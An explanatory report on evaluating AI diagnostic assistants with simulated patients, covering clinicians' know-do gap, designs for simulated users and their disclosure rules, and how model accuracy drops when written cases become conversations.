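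Effort is another likely cause. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* argues that lack of knowledge can't explain poor care when the same doctors manage the same case well in a vignette. Clinicians give a vignette interview their full attention, but when they see a patient they also have a queue to get through and want to go home. In Bihar, practitioners who worked longer hours asked the actors fewer questions. Those in public facilities also asked far fewer, but only about seven of the 340 worked in one, so this is weak evidence about public employment. Mohanan and colleagues were puzzled that private practitioners did so badly, since they should profit from giving better care. They suggest that patients may be unable to tell good care from bad, which would leave practitioners little financial reward for the extra effort.

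If effort is the main cause, the gap should shrink when somebody is watching. The Myanmar results fit this, since the practitioners knew they were being observed both times. The Ethiopian results fit it less well. In *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice*, 38.0% of health workers showed good overall knowledge of how to assess a sick child, but only 21.3% assessed children well under observation. Forewarning can't explain the contrast between countries, because the American doctors knew that actors might come during the year, and practitioners in Bihar and Sichuan had also agreed to such visits.

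Local conditions matter too, because a vignette may describe a better-equipped clinic than the clinician has. In the rural Chinese study *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, interviewers told providers to assume they had any diagnostic equipment and treatment they needed. A provider who orders a lung test for the vignette but not for an actor may not have the machine. The child's absence in Bihar complicates the comparison in a similar way. About a quarter of practitioners asked the father to bring in the child with diarrhoea, which was reasonable, although 92.7% prescribed something anyway.

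The clinicians were also very different. Peabody's team tested hospital-trained physicians, while most of those in Bihar and Delhi had no standard medical degree. But better training doesn't reliably close the gap. In Sichuan, the township providers knew more about diabetes than the village doctors but had a larger gap, at least on the strict "type 2" scoring.

### Most of these vignettes were interactive

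The Indian and Chinese vignettes were closer to an OSCE station than to a written case. *Assessing competence of mid-level providers delivering primary health care in India* (Garg, Tripathi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. One interviewer plays the patient, opens with a complaint such as "I am a 30-year-old woman with fever", and gives a standard answer to each relevant question the clinician asks. The clinician then states a diagnosis and treatment. In Sichuan, the mock patient began with "Doctor, I've been very thirsty recently", and the actors who later visited the clinics used the same script.

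The clinicians therefore had to draw out the facts in both tests, and the main difference was that in one they knew the patient was pretending. Peabody's computerised vignettes also followed the order of a real visit, from history to treatment, instead of presenting the whole case at once.

A static vignette of the kind usually given to an AI assistant also removes the questioning, so the 63-point gap in Delhi is no guide to how far an assistant's score would fall if the same case became a conversation. The gap is better evidence that good performance in an announced simulation may not carry over to ordinary work. But its size doesn't transfer to AI systems, because fatigue and a full waiting room can't affect them as they affect a doctor.

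### A commercial product and an outside test

Peabody's method later became a product called Clinical Performance and Value vignettes. *Randomized prospective trial to detect and distinguish between medication nonadherence, drug-drug interactions* states that QURE Healthcare owns the vignettes and that several of the trial's authors were affiliated with the company. TRC Healthcare's promotional page, *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, presents the 2004 study as validation of QURE's vignettes. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries of Eastern Europe* claims that the vignettes outperform medical records and direct observation.

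Researchers have also used the product to evaluate other products. *Clinical Utility of a Comprehensive, Whole Genome CMA Testing Platform in Pediatrics*, a randomised trial of a genetic test, measured how well paediatricians managed simulated patients. A higher score in such a trial is good evidence that doctors know how to use the test, but the know-do studies give reason to doubt that they would always do so in their clinics.

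Commercial interest makes tests by other teams more valuable, though it doesn't make the original findings wrong. In *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud (2015) ran one such test on individual doctors in seven French maternity units. They turned real cases of severe bleeding after childbirth into vignettes that unfolded in steps, and changed any details that might identify the patient. Each of 30 obstetricians received two cases they had managed themselves at least a year earlier and two that colleagues had managed.

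The obstetricians chose the same final treatment as in the record for 82% of their own cases, but for only 48% of their colleagues' cases. This suggests that their answers to the vignettes reflected how each doctor practises, beyond what most doctors would do. Memory is unlikely to explain the difference, because only one of the 30 correctly picked out their own two cases from the four when asked, fewer than the five or so expected from guessing.

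This is the best evidence here that a vignette can predict an individual's decisions, but the vignettes supplied the facts, so they didn't test how doctors question patients. The doctors were also choosing among major treatments in an emergency, when they were presumably trying hard in real life too. Even so, in five cases they had performed an immediate hysterectomy in reality but tried other treatments first in the vignette. Rousseau and colleagues suggest that a written case can't reproduce the urgency, and that some doctors may have given the answer they knew the guidelines favoured.

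### Do actor-based licensing scores predict later practice?

Canadian doctors took both a written licensing examination and one with actors, which allows a different kind of comparison. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed 3,424 doctors who had taken the actor-based examination between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators had received 1,116 complaints about them and upheld 696 after investigation.

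The written examination had about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 short clinical problems. These problems asked only about decisions where a mistake could affect the patient. The actor-based examination had 20 stations and gave separate scores for gathering information, solving problems and communicating. The communication score had a correlation of only 0.14 with the overall written score. Some of this weakness came from unreliable measurement, since examiners scored communication at just three or four stations. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

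0.14 / √(0.41 × 0.92) ≈ 0.23

Even after the correction, a doctor's written score said little about how well he or she would communicate with an actor.

Communication was also the only actor-based score that clearly predicted complaints. A communication score two standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between a strong candidate and a weak one, was associated with a 38% higher rate of upheld complaints. The scores for gathering information and solving problems had no detectable relationship with complaints. Among the written scores, a decision-making score two standard deviations lower was associated with a 51% higher rate.

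The communication score still helped predict complaints after the researchers adjusted for the written decision-making score. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication received 236 of the 696 upheld complaints (34%), at 1.43 times the rate of the other doctors after adjustment for characteristics such as specialty and sex. If they had matched the others' rate, there would have been about 10% fewer complaints overall (0.34 × 0.43 / 1.43). Adjusting for the written decision-making score reduced this to 9.2%. For complaints about the quality of care, the written score was the stronger predictor, and the communication score no longer added a statistically significant amount.

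Complaints are an imperfect measure of care, because a patient may complain about a rude doctor but never notice a wrong prescription. *The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study of the Association between Scores Achieved* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2009), a later report for the Medical Council of Canada, looked at what happened to patients.

| Outcome | What predicted it |
|---|---|
| Emergency visits for badly controlled asthma | Written decision-making score: 36% lower risk with a higher score |
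| Stopping blood-pressure drugs in the first two months | Written overall score: 26% lower risk |
| Stopping them in the following four months | Communication score with actors: 20% lower risk |
| Breast-cancer screening | Communication score with actors: 28% more screening, the largest effect of any score |
| Choice of cost-effective blood-pressure drugs | Neither examination |

Each figure compares doctors two standard deviations apart on the score. The pattern is plausible, because persuading a patient to keep taking tablets depends more on conversation than treating asthma correctly does. It also comes partly from testing many scores against many outcomes, which makes some chance findings likely. Oddly, male doctors with higher overall scores on either examination prescribed more antibiotics for viral infections. The Medical Council runs both examinations, helped to fund the research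 and employed some of the authors.

The findings support keeping some test of communication alongside written cases, but they support some parts of an actor-based examination more than others. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the information-gathering stations failed to predict complaints because their content hadn't been chosen as carefully as that of the written decision problems. They recommend testing whether doctors ask the questions that are critical in each case and that doctors tend to miss.

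## How is a simulated user built, and how does it decide what to reveal?

A standardized patient learns a case record and a rule for what to disclose, and improvises the rest. A simulated user also needs a record and a rule, and designers of dialogue systems found a way to supply both well before language models could hold a conversation.

### A goal and a stack of things to say

Jost Schatzmann and colleagues introduced the agenda-based simulator in 2007 to train systems that carry out tasks for a user. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) explains that each conversation starts from a randomly generated goal, which the system in training can't see. The goal contains constraints (what the user wants) and requests (what the user wants to find out). According to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), the simulator turns each constraint into an INFORM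 act and each request into a REQUEST act, then stacks them above a BYE act. On every turn the simulated user takes one or more acts off the top of this stack, called the agenda, and the system's replies can push new acts onto it. *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020) applies the design to recommendation systems, where the conversation ends when the agenda is empty.

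In an invented example, a customer wants to cancel a flight and learn how much money will come back.

| Event | Agenda afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| Start | INFORM(cancel flight), INFORM(booking K7Q2), REQUEST(refund amount), BYE |
| Customer takes off one act and asks to cancel | INFORM(booking K7Q2), REQUEST(refund amount), BYE |
| System asks for a surname | INFORM(surname Ortiz), INFORM(booking K7Q2), REQUEST(refund amount), BYE |
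| Customer takes off two acts and gives surname and booking number | REQUEST(refund amount), BYE |

Probabilities govern how the agenda changes in this design. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* makes this point to correct the many writers who call the design rule-based. Experts set these probabilities by hand in the 2007 version, but designers can also learn them from data, as Schatzmann and Steve Young did in 2009.

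An agenda makes disclosure easy to control, since the customer can only say what is on the stack, but it also narrows the customer's range of behaviour. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* warns that a system tuned too closely to one simulator may do badly with another simulator or with people. Agendas are still in use, and *ARGUS* (2026) presents a new agenda-driven simulator.

### The usual design with a language model

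A language model can replace the stack with written instructions. Most current simulators follow roughly this outline:

```
record  = the facts of the case and what the user wants
persona = how the user talks and feels
rule    = which facts to volunteer, give on request or hold back

message = opening line
history = [message]

repeat:
    reply = assistant(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply gives final advice, or the turn limit is reached: stop
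    message = user_model(record, persona, rule, history)
    if message is the end signal: stop
    add message to history

score(history)
```

The assistant receives only the conversation history, while the user model also receives the full record and must select the parts that the latest question calls for. The stopping rule also affects the score, because a low turn limit penalises an assistant that asks many careful questions.

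A well-known example outside medicine is τ-bench, a customer-service test that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The assistant handles 50 tasks for an airline and 114 for a shop, and a language model plays the customer. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the customer's instructions mix facts with behaviour. A scenario might include a booking number and an instruction to be upset and insist on compensation. Some scenarios script a whole negotiation, such as an airline task in which the customer must insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling.

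The behavioural instructions introduced error. When a scenario described the customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, whereas GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such instructions and 514 without them. Zhu and colleagues removed the instructions, leaving only the facts and the task, and ran the test with GPT-4.1 as the assistant and six different models as the customer. Average success rose from 61.4% to 68.4% in the shop test but hardly changed in the airline test (48.7% and 48.3%). Part of the shop test's difficulty therefore came from acting instructions that each model followed differently. This makes it hard to compare two assistants' scores if different models played their customers.

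### Why a plain prompt reveals too much

Developers train assistant models to give complete, well-organised answers, and the models still do this when they play a user. If a doctor asks a simulated patient where it hurts, the reply may include the onset, the severity and two other symptoms. The prompt tells the model to hold facts back, but that instruction competes with its training, and the same prompt contains those facts.

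Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested how well models stay in the user's role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A person who needed help presumably wouldn't supply it. GPT-4o stayed in role in only 39% of 2,000 such exchanges, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in 80%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulators with people and also found that a stronger assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user.

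A simulated patient who overshares makes the conversation little more than a written case. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in psychiatry. Two psychology experts interviewed simulated patients built from 30 real cases. For each case, each expert interviewed one of two versions of the patient without knowing which. In the plain version, the model received the case description and an instruction to play the patient. The experts flagged excessive disclosure in 11 of the 30 interviews with this version and artificial expression in 12.

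The other version used a structured profile that gives each fact one of four disclosure levels. The patient may volunteer the fact, mention it when the topic comes up, give it only in answer to a direct question, or withhold it at first because it is sensitive. With these profiles, excessive disclosure fell to 3 interviews in 30 and artificial expression to 2. The experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 cases, up from 24, so the more reserved patients were no harder to diagnose. The profiles also added a life story, personality traits and rules for sensitive behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show which addition helped.

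### Choosing the fact before writing the reply

Disclosure levels in a prompt are only instructions, and the model can still see the whole record. A stricter design hides most of the record from the model that writes the reply. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this for psychiatric interviews by splitting each turn into two stages, alignment and generation.

In the alignment stage, a model reads the doctor's question and picks the one item in the hidden profile that the question targets, or "none". In the generation stage, a model writes the reply using that item and the conversation so far. This model isn't given the rest of the clinical profile, so it can't reveal those details. If the first stage returned "none", the patient expresses uncertainty or says they haven't noticed such a problem.

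For the woman with the headache, the question "How did it start?" would match the onset, and the second stage would receive only a sentence about the pain hitting her all at once on the stairs. "Does light bother you?" would match nothing, because her record doesn't mention light.

Before any interview, Shin and colleagues had a model write an everyday first-person sentence for every item to keep clinical terms out of the answers. They made 345 patients by combining each of 115 clinical profiles, which covered 23 disorders, with three personas. Three clinical psychologists rated a sample of 46 conversations, and the majority ratings averaged 4.65 out of 5 for realism and 4.72 for keeping to the profile.

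The design helps with scoring because the evaluator can trace every new fact to the question that drew it out. But it also makes the patient less forthcoming than many people would be. A doctor who asks about sleep, appetite and mood in one message gets an answer about only one. Shin and colleagues told the doctor models to ask one thing at a time. That instruction is fair within their test but would disadvantage an assistant that normally asks several questions together.

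Facts the record leaves out are also difficult to handle. One of the three psychologists gave lower marks for fidelity because the simulated patients denied symptoms that their profiles didn't mention. Shin and colleagues kept this behaviour, reasoning that each profile fully meets the criteria for its disorder, so any symptom it omits is absent. That is reasonable for their purpose, but in the headache case, a "no" about light sensitivity would add a clinical fact that the case's author never considered, while "I'm not sure" would be an odd answer to such a simple question. Case authors can avoid this problem only by writing down the negative answers too.

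Simulators that follow the same rules can still produce different results. GPT 5.4 took an average of 15.1 turns to reach a diagnosis when GPT 5.6 Terra played the patient, and 10.6 when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Shin and colleagues' automated ratings suggest caution about either choice, because they rated the Gemini patient as more realistic but less faithful to its profile. The researchers don't compare the two-stage design with a single prompt, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

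### Facts that the assistant has to earn

A person may hide suicidal thoughts or heavy drinking from a doctor who seems dismissive, even when asked. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) gives each hidden fact a trust threshold and an opening condition, and releases the fact only when the conversation has met both. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays level when they are neutral and falls when they are dismissive. As in DIPSY, the model that writes the reply receives only what the program has released. The project is unfinished and meant for training psychiatrists, but an evaluator could use the same mechanism to test an assistant.

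*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed simulated user for testing companion chatbots, which people use for emotional support. The simulated user has five gates, numbered 0 to 4. Gate 0 is always open. Gate 1 requires a relevant open question or a natural continuation of the topic. Gates 2 to 4 require, in turn, that the user has felt heard, felt safe and come to trust the companion deeply. Each item in the user's profile is a surface fact, a feeling or a deep vulnerability, and the user can reveal deep vulnerabilities only at gate 4. After each message from the companion, the program classifies what the companion did and updates the gate.

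| What the companion does | Effect on the gate |
|---|---|
| Reflects or names a feeling accurately | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
| Does so for at least two exchanges in a row | Rises from 2 to 3 |
| Accepts a disclosed feeling without avoiding it or lecturing | Rises from 3 to 4 |
| Otherwise continues to listen well | No change |
| Rushes into advice | No change, but the run of good exchanges starts again |
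| Replies blandly | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
| Judges, lectures or touches a known sore point | Falls by 1, and the user becomes guarded about the subject |

Suppose the companion correctly names the user's loneliness and the gate rises from 0 to 2. Two more good exchanges raise it to 3. If the companion then lectures the user about getting out more, the gate drops back to 2, and the companion has to earn gates 3 and 4 before the user can reveal anything deeper. Even when a gate is open, the user may choose not to disclose anything.

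Liu and colleagues point out that the rules have an odd consequence at gate 4, where a bland reply drops the user to gate 1 but a lecture drops the user only to gate 3. After a lecture, though not after a bland reply, the user may stay guarded about the subject even once the gate has reopened.

The gates rest mainly on psychological theories of how people open up to each other. Liu and colleagues had about 31,000 rated conversations between real users and a companion chatbot, but the chatbot's conduct was rated good in only 2.28% of them, so the data can't show much about what people reveal to a good listener. They therefore generated conversations in which the program imposed the gates, then trained the simulator on a mixture of these and real ones. Without the synthetic conversations, the gating almost entirely disappeared. Training without each profile's gate information also changed the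 ranking of 12 companion systems more than a repeat run did, so the gates affect what the test measures.

A gate suits a fact the simulated user has a reason to hide, such as drinking that a patient is ashamed of. The woman with the headache wants help and has no reason to hide how the pain began, so a gate there would reward the assistant for warmth when the case depends on whether it asks one good question.

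### Learning from real users

All the designs so far rely on somebody's idea of how users behave. A simulated user can instead be trained on conversations people have had with chatbots. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on 343,951 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. They reversed the usual training, so the model learned to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. A conversation with five user messages yields six training examples, one for each message and one for ending the conversation.

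For every conversation, another model wrote a short summary of what the user was trying to achieve, and UserLM learned to follow such summaries. The stated aim lets an evaluator steer the model towards the task they want to test. Naous and colleagues deliberately kept the summaries general, because a model given every detail merely repeats its instructions.

UserLM resembled people more closely than prompted assistants did on most of the measures. An AI-text detector rated its opening messages 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real users and 3% for GPT-4o. UserLM also ended conversations at more natural points. On a 100-point score that penalises both missed and premature endings, it scored 63.5 and GPT-4o scored 1.4.

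A simulated user can sound natural and still depart from its case. In simulated programming and arithmetic tasks, UserLM added demands that weren't in its instructions at a rate of 43.8%, against 1.1% for GPT-4o. It might, for example, insist that a function be called "rabbit". GPT-4o as the assistant scored 57.4% with UserLM as the user and 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user. Naous and colleagues attribute the lower score to more realistic conditions, but some of the difference may come from the extra demands. Such an addition is a nuisance in a programming task, but in a medical case it could be a new symptom, which might change the correct answer.

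Zhu and colleagues use the same collection for RealUserSim, but they take only the manner of speaking from real people and leave the facts to the scenario. GPT-4o read each user's messages and wrote a profile of up to 15 commands, with examples quoted from that user. One profile includes a command to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation. The examples matter because commands alone can lead to caricature. There are 7,275 profiles, though about two-thirds are each based on a single conversation, and the users are mostly young and well educated.

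To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether simulated and real conversations matched on five aspects. The average match rate rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them. One aspect, the user's level of knowledge, matched in 93% of cases with or without profiles. Excluding that aspect, the average rose from 6.9% to 33.3%. This is a larger improvement, but two-thirds of the judgements were still mismatches.

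It is hard to keep a simulated user's style from changing the facts it conveys. In τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues gave the simulated customers random profiles and told them to follow the scenario for content and the profile for style. One customer was supposed to cancel two named reservations, but in a terse style it asked the assistant to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the assistant cancelled four. Another was supposed to refuse a cancellation, but a hesitant, agreeable style led it to accept at once. The assistant was only partly to blame for these failures, because the customers did not convey or follow their instructions.

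Average success fell by 3.2 points for the airline and 3.5 for the shop when the customers had profiles. The results for individual simulators are erratic. Zhu and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b ignored the profiles entirely, yet success in the shop fell by 15.5 points with this simulator, the largest change of all. Something other than the profiles must have caused that fall. Without gpt-oss-20b, the average drop is 5.3 points for the airline and 1.1 for the shop.

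*Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) extracted user profiles from real dialogues, although Zhu and colleagues present the later RealUserSim as the first simulator grounded in real behavioural data. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) goes further by learning a numerical representation of users, from which it can generate new users as well as copy observed ones.

### Omission, vagueness, error, denial and invention

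An assistant may not learn the truth from a simulated user for several reasons, only some of which are faults. Suppose the headache record also lists cocaine use.

| Kind | What the woman does | Can a designer intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Doesn't mention the sudden onset because nobody asks | Yes |
| Vagueness | Says that the pain "came on while I was out" | Yes |
| Honest error | Says that it built up over the morning, and believes it | Yes, if the record includes the mistaken belief |
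| Denial | Says that she never takes drugs | Yes, if the record includes the reason for hiding it |
| Invented fact | Reports a fever that she doesn't have | No |

The distinction affects how an evaluator should score the conversation. An assistant can overcome an omission by asking and vagueness by asking again. It may overcome a denial by explaining why the question matters. But no question is certain to expose an honest error that the patient never doubts. If an assistant reasons correctly from a false account of the onset, the evaluator can learn little about its skill from a wrong diagnosis. The assistant might still deserve blame for failing to send the woman for tests.

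A simulated patient's honest mistakes and facts invented by the model look the same in a transcript, since both contradict the record. An evaluator can tell them apart only if the case description includes both what is true and what the patient believes. If the prompt contains only "you have a poor memory", the model has to make up the mistakes, and they may differ between runs of the same case.

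Vagueness is safer to build into a simulated user. Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, started from PatientSim, an existing simulator that varies a patient's personality, command of the language, recall and confusion. They found that its patients still described symptoms in too much detail. Their own simulated patients are deliberately vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like, when it began, how long it lasts and what makes it better or worse. Talkative patients hide the gaps behind irrelevant detail, and articulate ones offer their own diagnosis instead of a description. Three annotators checked 265 replies and found that only two (0.75%) contradicted the patient's profile, although this check could miss invented details about things the profile doesn't cover.

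### VeriSim: adding noise and checking the facts

In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) try to make simulated patients harder to interview without letting them invent symptoms. They define six kinds of communication noise, each scaled from 0 (an ideal patient) to 4 (extreme).

| Kind of noise | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Forgets minor details | Confuses the timeline and may merge separate episodes |
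| Health literacy | Mostly accurate, with some medical terms | Very basic words and vague locations |
| Emotional state | Slightly worried | Very anxious, exaggerates every symptom |
| Communication style | Tells extra stories but returns to the point | Constantly changes the subject |
| Social and cultural factors | Hesitates over very sensitive topics | Denies stigmatised behaviour until the doctor probes with empathy |
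| Beliefs and reasoning | Mentions internet research | Insists on a self-diagnosis |

A language model first writes a reply from the patient's record, the conversation and the assigned noise. Its prompt forbids volunteering symptoms or naming the diagnosis, and limits replies to 50 words. The same model, acting as a checker, then splits the reply into separate medical claims. For each claim, a search program retrieves the five closest entries from an index of medical terms, along with details such as a drug's class or the body part involved. The checker compares each claim with these entries and the full record, and marks it as supported or fabricated.

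If a patient takes metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, "I take my blood pressure pill" passes even though the record never uses those words. "I take my diabetes pill" fails if the patient has no diabetes. Very vague claims, such as "I feel weird", also pass because they can't be checked. When a reply fails, the first model gets specific feedback and up to two more tries. If the last try still contains a fabrication, the simulated patient says something like "I'm not sure, can you ask me something else?"

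The checker also tests whether an omission fits the assigned noise and whether the patient has contradicted an earlier statement. The rule against contradictions is hard to reconcile with the design, because a patient who first denies drinking and later admits it contradicts the first answer.

The checker caught 71 of 79 fabrications and wrongly rejected 5 of 121 supported claims in a set of 200 that two clinicians had labelled. In full conversations, the rate of invented content was 24.2% without checking, 17.8% when a prompt alone told the model to check, and 6.7% with the complete system. Realism ratings fell slightly, from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5. The remaining errors matter in a test of diagnosis. In one published conversation, a young man with a new HIV infection opens by complaining of a terrible headache and later describes it at length, although headache is not on the printed list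 of his symptoms.

Mansouri and colleagues tested seven models as doctors on 300 cases, some synthetic and some from emergency department records, for a total of 2,100 noisy conversations. Each noisy patient had two kinds of noise at levels 1 to 3. The baseline used the same patients at level 0.

| Doctor model | Correct diagnosis, level 0 | Correct diagnosis, noisy | Increase in conversation length |
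|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 35.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 36.0% |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 55.1% |

Accuracy fell by 15 to 25 points and conversations became 34% to 55% longer. The small models lost more accuracy, and extra medical training did little to prevent the loss. All seven models are old by late 2026, and current ones may do better. The scoring method probably doesn't explain the gap, which changed by no more than half a point when Mansouri and colleagues graded two of the models by exact wording, by diagnostic code and with a judge model.

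They attribute 43.6% of the failures to patients who misled the doctor with irrelevant or emotional talk, 38.2% to everyday terms the doctor never clarified, and 18.2% to diagnosing too early. The scoring can be harsh. In one example, a 54-year-old woman with chest pain, palpitations and breathlessness is having a panic attack but insists it's her heart. The model orders an ECG and blood tests to rule out a heart problem and mentions anxiety as another possibility. Many doctors would do the same, but this counts as a failure because the recorded diagnosis is a panic attack.

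### Are the noise levels calibrated to real patients?

Mansouri and colleagues support each kind of noise with medical literature. For example, they cite findings that 36% of American adults have limited health literacy and that people reported only 17.4% of the past strokes visible on their brain scans. These figures show that the barriers are real, but not how often a patient in an emergency department would be at level 1 or level 3, or how often two barriers occur together. Mansouri and colleagues did not fit the levels to recordings of real consultations.

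VeriSim gives each patient two kinds of noise, a number chosen by testing different numbers with one model, Qwen-2.5-72B. One kind lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, two by 15.3 and three by 18.0. According to VeriSim, one kind understated the difficulty of a real encounter, while three made patients less believable. The size of the main result therefore depends partly on this choice. If half of all patients had no noise, 30% had one kind and 20% had two, the average loss for the same model would be about 6 points (0.3 × 9.7 + 0.2 × 15.3). That mixture is invented, but VeriSim's results don't show whether it is further from reality than giving every patient two kinds.

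The baseline is artificial too. A level 0 patient remembers exact dates and times and says "epigastric pain" instead of "stomach ache". Few real patients talk like that, so the comparison is between an unusually clear patient and a deliberately difficult one. The error could also go the other way, because VeriSim's patients don't ask questions or become more open during the conversation.

A physician and a nurse rated 300 of the conversations and gave them a mean of 4.05 out of 5 for realism. They could see which kinds of noise each patient was supposed to show. Their ratings are evidence that such patients could exist, but not of how common they are. Clinicians did not interview the simulated patients. If experienced doctors also lost 15 points with them, the drop would reflect the patients more than the models.

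To calibrate the simulator, researchers would need recordings of real consultations and independent knowledge of the facts, for instance from later tests. They could then count how often patients omitted, misremembered, denied or were vague about each kind of fact, and set the simulator to the same frequencies. Until somebody does this, VeriSim is best read as a stress test. It shows that these seven models get worse as patients become harder to interview, but it can't predict how many diagnoses the models would miss in an ordinary clinic.

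## How much do scores change when the same case becomes a conversation?

VeriSim compared clear simulated patients with difficult ones. Other researchers have compared how accurately models diagnose from a written case and from a conversation about the same case. Most of the models they tested were less accurate when they had to ask for the facts. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 13 percentage points to a loss of 46.

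### One set of cases in four versions

Johri and colleagues' CRAFT-MD test gives the most detailed breakdown. Of its 2,000 cases, 1,800 come from a collection of US licensing questions and 100 from a public question bank on skin disease. Dermatologists wrote the other 100 for the study, so the models can't have memorised them.

The simulated patient had the vignette and instructions to answer in one sentence of plain language, without going beyond the question. The model under test had instructions to ask one short question at a time about age, sex, symptoms, medical history and medication, and to stop only when it was completely confident. Each model held five conversations per case, or 10,000 in all. It then had to give a diagnosis from four different inputs.

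| What the model received | GPT-4, four answer options | GPT-4, no options |
|---|---|---|
| The vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its whole conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The patient's opening complaint only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A summary of what the patient said in the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

The options appeared only after the conversation had ended, so the model couldn't use them to choose its questions.

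GPT-3.5 and two small open models also scored lower in conversation than on vignettes, by 8 to 21 points with answer options and 10 to 21 without. LLaMA-2-7b had the smallest drop with options, but this doesn't indicate good interviewing. It scored 39.5% on the vignettes, where guessing would give 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

Guessing also makes GPT-4's loss look smaller when answer options are given. Its score drops by a similar number of points with and without options, but the drop is 24% of the vignette score with options and 46% without.

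### Facts never obtained and facts poorly combined

The summary separates two explanations for the loss. A model might do badly in conversation because it never obtained the facts, or because it obtained them and failed to put them together. Johri and colleagues took the patient's answers from each conversation and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them as a single paragraph in the style of a vignette. If scattered facts were the main problem, the paragraph should have restored most of the lost accuracy. GPT-4 rose only from 62.7% to 66.9%:

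19.3 points lost = 15.1 still lost with the summary + 4.2 recovered

By this estimate, missing facts explain about 78% of GPT-4's loss and poor integration about 22%. Without options, the summary recovered only 0.8 of the 22.2 points GPT-4 had lost, which was not statistically significant. The proportions vary by model. With options, Mistral-v2-7b recovered 8.7 of the 21.1 points it had lost.

This split is approximate, because GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries from the patient's answers without seeing the questions. An answer such as "No, never" means nothing on its own, and some summaries lacked facts crucial to the diagnosis. A summary can therefore contain less information than the conversation, in which case the 4.2 points understate the harm done by scattering.

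GPT-4's questions raised its accuracy by 10.7 points over the opening complaint alone when it had answer options, and doubled it when it did not. Dermatologists read 180 of the conversations, 45 for each model, and judged that GPT-4 had collected all the relevant history in 71% of its conversations and GPT-3.5 in 31%. The simulated patient gave relevant and complete answers 94% of the time, so most of the missing facts were probably ones the models had not asked about.

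However, some facts were missing because of the model's instructions, which mentioned only history, symptoms and medication. Some vignettes also include examination findings and laboratory results, so a model that followed the instructions exactly could still fail to obtain the finding that settled the case. It is unknown how much of the 15.1 points this explains.

Removing the answer options lowered GPT-4's score even more than the conversation did. Recognising the right diagnosis in a list is easier than producing it, and some vignettes also fitted several diagnoses until the list ruled the others out. Without options, the models did better on the skin cases that had only one plausible answer. The grading was also strict, since a diagnosis more specific than the reference counted as wrong. One dermatologist scored 86% on the skin vignettes with options and another scored 87% without them,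 so specialists seem to have needed the list much less than the models did.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The models CRAFT-MD tested, including the November 2023 version of GPT-4, are all obsolete, but one result suggests that progress on vignettes may not fully carry over to conversation. The second version of Mistral 7B scored 19.6 points higher than the first on vignettes with answer options but only 9.5 points higher in conversation, so the better model had the wider gap between the two formats.

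*Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges* repeats the comparison with somewhat newer models and 815 cases from a medical journal. It also removes one of CRAFT-MD's weaknesses by letting the model request examination findings, laboratory results and imaging from a second program.

| Model | Vignette, options | Conversation, options | Conversation, no options |
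|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79.8% | 69.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 51.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.9% | 49.7% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 3 70B | 69.0% | 34.0% | 9.3% |

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), lost 10.7 points, less than half as much as GPT-4o. Reasoning alone can't explain o1's smaller loss, because the distilled DeepSeek model also reasons and lost 35.0 points, the most of the four models.

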